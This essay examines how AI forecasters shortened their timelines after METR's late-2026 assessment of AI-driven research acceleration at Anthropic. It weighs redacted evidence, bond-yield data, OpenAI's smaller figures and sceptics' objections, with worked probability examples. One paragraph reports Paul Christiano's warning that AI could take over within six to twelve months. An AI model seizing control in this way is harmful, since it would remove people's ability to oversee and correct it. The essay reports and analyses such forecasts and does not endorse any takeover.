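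The analysis also has very few independent observations. The longer windows cover 61 trading days each, or 1,830 in total, but the whole period had only about 800 trading days, so each day falls into more than two windows on average. The analysis has to divide each day's change in yields between several releases. The result holds when any single release is removed, but it can lose statistical significance when two or three are. It is suggestive evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously, but very weak evidence about when they expect it.

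Yields have since risen substantially. In August 2026, inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies reached their highest level in more than a decade (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank suggested that investors might be expecting an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Yields moved in the direction Chow and colleagues predicted, but AI companies and governments were also selling far more bonds, which raises yields even if nobody changes their timeline.

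The bank ING has tried to separate these causes. It estimates that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term US yields, and that about 70% of AI's share comes from hopes of higher productivity and growth (Financial Express, *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*). Those hopes would then account for about 14% of the rise, with inflation and government deficits as the largest causes. Even this 14% doesn't measure expectations of AGI, because investors could expect AI to make businesses more productive for decades without ever replacing most of their workers.

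## What does the shift of November 2026 show?

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, and several other well-known forecasters shortened their timelines the same month. Many of them explained why, so we can try to separate the effect of the new evidence from other influences.

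### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

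The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. But Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated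 or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant and didn't yet leave the most important work to it. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

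Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company.

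Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the cofounder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

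METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but readers of the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.2.

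Five days after METR's report came out, Anthropic told investors that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic bases this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest released model met the threshold. Anyone who took the filing as a measurement of existing models would have misread it.

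### Who moved, and how far

The AI Futures Project reacted most strongly. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They named METR's report as the biggest reason.

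They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives almost the same number. A speed-up that large put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the team had judged that events overall were moving more slowly than in the scenario, but that comparison also covered test scores, revenue and other developments.

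Doubling the pace isn't enough to explain Lifland's shift. If SAR was due in mid-2030 at the old pace, it was about 3.6 years away in November 2026. At twice the pace it would take 1.8 years and arrive around September 2028. Lifland's old forecast already assumed that AI would speed up research to some extent, so the doubling explains even less of the shift. To forecast 2027, he also had to believe that progress would accelerate further or that less work remained than he had thought.

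The team used several methods to estimate the new date:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
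| Keep only the runs of the team's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods depend on Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate, so an error in those would affect them together.

The earliest date is also the most questionable. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. By keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate, the team assumed that the estimate was about right and that the model could still predict what would happen next, despite having assigned that speed-up such a low probability.

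Suppose a forecaster trusts the model's 4%, and thinks METR would report a speed-up this large 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real then rises only to about 17%:

0.04 × 0.5 / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 0.17

A forecaster who ends up nearly certain of the speed-up must therefore have trusted METR's measurement much more than this, or the model much less. Lifland and colleagues did doubt their model and looked for reasons why it had been wrong, but they reached no firm conclusion.

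Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, also shifted strongly toward shorter timelines but gave no date. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he moved because AI was already helping research more, and improving faster, than he had realised. He was more cautious about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability. That requires better AI to provide more research labour, the labour to produce more research, and the research to produce better AI. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step but only slightly more confident about the second, because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. He ended up less convinced of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project.

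Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, gave the most alarming warning. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thought AI could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. That timeframe isn't a median date for any milestone, so we can't compare it directly with Lifland's 2027. Someone can think a takeover within a year is likely enough to justify a pause and still expect SAR to arrive later.

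Dwarkesh Patel announced a new forecast on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz covers the new forecast among the reactions to METR, but Patel gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason, so Patel might have changed the forecast that month even if METR had published nothing.

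Ege Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, still expected full automation much later than 2027. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, from late November, Erdil gave a median of 2040. This may be somewhat earlier than Erdil's previous estimates, which were several decades away. Erdil also took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, giving about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

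### The same report, read by two people

Suppose Kira and Leo each think there is a 30% chance that they live in a "fast world", where SAR arrives by the end of 2027. Both expect that METR would probably report a doubling in such a world. They disagree about how likely it would be to report one in a slow world:

| | Chance of the report in the fast world | Chance of the report in the slow world | Belief before | Belief after |
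|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kira | 80% | 40% | 30% | 46% |
| Leo | 80% | 8% | 30% | 81% |

A probability of 30% is odds of 3:7. Kira thinks the report is twice as likely in the fast world, so her odds become 6:7, or 46%. Leo thinks it is ten times as likely, so his become 30:7, or 81%.

Kira has sensible reasons for her 40%. Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals, its index might favour tidy tasks, or a real doubling might fade before AI can replace researchers. Leo thinks METR's staff would have noticed most of these problems during their eleven weeks with the internal data. The public report won't settle their disagreement, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that could.

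A third reader, Maya, also starts at 30%, but she takes the companies' statements seriously during the summer and autumn. She thinks those statements are five times as likely in the fast world, which raises her to 68% by October. METR's report then doubles her odds and brings her to 81%. Leo ignored the companies until METR confirmed their statements, and then accepted all the evidence at once. He also ends at 81%, but his estimate rises 51 percentage points in November, compared with 13 for Maya.

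### Had the companies already said it?

Mowshowitz had the same complaint about people like Leo. He thought METR's findings were consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, so anyone who revised their forecast substantially was probably right to do so but had made a mistake earlier. He revised his own forecast only slightly. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others now expected superintelligence that year.

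Much of the evidence was public before November. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. On 8 July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that coding agents were more than doubling the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described coding agents as "meaningfully accelerating research progress", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

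The closest figures came from the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report. The estimate in the Haiku 5.5 document was 1.7. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, mainly because METR could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

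But people had good reasons to doubt the companies' claims. Both companies benefit from appearing to progress quickly, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's figures also ranged from a 1.5-fold speed-up to employees' sense that they were 12 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called an earlier claim of a fourfold gain very unlikely, but acknowledged that anyone who believed it should expect radically shorter timelines. METR then agreed with the sceptics that the employees' estimates were poor evidence, though it found that progress had sped up.

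Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore fairer to some people than to others. By late October, a careful reader had estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 and should have allowed for considerable acceleration. But the company documents alone gave them less reason to believe that AI was the main cause, or that an outside group would find no obvious bottleneck. The AI Futures Project's previous forecasts also came out in August, so its November revision covers almost three months of news, and we can't attribute the whole revision to METR.

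### The smaller speed-up at OpenAI

Later in November, OpenAI published its own measurements. On its internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Epoch's estimate was 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 1.17 times Epoch's, much less than METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic.

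The two ratios have different baselines. METR's begins in March 2024, before the first widely known reasoning models, when progress was slower. Epoch's begins after those models had appeared, so the 14 points already include some of the acceleration. Epoch's period also overlaps with OpenAI's, which pushes the ratio toward 1. And if OpenAI had sped up only in the summer of 2026, an average that starts a year earlier would hide most of the speedup.

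Even so, the gap is a good reason for caution. If AI is speeding up research at every leading company, the effect should eventually appear in all of their results. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models, also suggests that some of the 1.9 is specific to Anthropic. The company may have been catching up with competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Outsiders who applied a doubling to the whole industry went beyond METR's evidence.

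OpenAI's data on daily work gave some support to both sides. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the September one, estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. But success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

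OpenAI's researchers also said that people had come up with most of the main ideas behind its latest models. This fits METR's description of AI as an assistant. Someone who expects SAR in 2027 must believe that AI will soon be good at choosing ideas as well as carrying them out.

### Sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used the same kind of data to argue that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong. He calculated that AI could complete real tasks 80% of the time if they were about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

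Some of the gap was expected. METR bases its task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the code might take a tenth as long. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam argues that these differences don't explain 33-fold and 41-fold gaps. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

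The 80% requirement makes AI look particularly weak here. OpenAI's agents meet it only for 16-minute tasks, but they finish nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours. On real work, success seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, perhaps because it depends more on the type of task than on its length. The trend is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. If the new tasks are harder, AI can get better while its success rate barely changes.

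Naam's figures don't refute METR's main estimate, which is about the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks. A tool that is reliable for only 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time if it does hundreds of small jobs a day. The figures are a stronger objection to the next step, from AI that speeds up research to AI that does research without people. An AI that replaces a whole research staff has to handle long, unclear tasks, which METR's estimate leaves out.

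Naam also raises a second possible cause for Anthropic's acceleration, faster growth in spending and other inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this growth appeared to explain much of the acceleration, though they couldn't say how much of the gain came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but a company can also hire more people or run more experiments. METR saw internal data on headcount and compute and still thought AI was the main cause. Naam thinks it was irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the best evidence for that conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting that the hidden evidence made an even stronger case. But METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so it might not persuade everyone.

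### New data, a trusted messenger and mutual influence

Some of the new information was how unreleased models scored, which raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. That increase alone is too small to justify moving SAR from 2030 to 2027. METR's judgements about the role of AI and the lack of bottlenecks probably mattered more, but readers had to take much of the evidence for those judgements on trust.

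They had reasons to trust METR. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for failing to support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Both reviews suggest that METR wasn't merely repeating Anthropic's claims. The finding was also more convincing because it surprised the people who reported it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

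This kind of trust differs from copying someone's date. METR gave no date for SAR, so the AI Futures Project had to work out its own from METR's estimate. But readers who then adopted "2027" from the Project were deferring twice, first to METR about the speed-up and then to the Project about what it meant.

The forecasters also influence each other. The AI Futures Project used a simple model of Davidson's as one of its checks, and Davidson compared his conclusions with the Project's. Christiano discussed his forecast on Patel's podcast. In 2022, forum users named Ajeya Cotra as the person they deferred to most, apart from themselves. She now works at METR, as does Nikola Jurkovic, who helped the AI Futures Project with its forecasts. Each of them could have found a flaw in METR's reasoning, but their agreement is still much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of separate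 investigations would be.

Anthropic's behaviour also offers some evidence of what the company believes. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary by Tech Trenches, reports that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. A delay is stronger evidence of belief than a warning because the company gives up more by delaying. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the original schedule. The company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month on 26 October, before METR's report, so the decision can't have been a reaction to how that report was received.

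On 20 November METR followed up with tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have to rely even more on companies' internal data and on the few outsiders allowed to see it.
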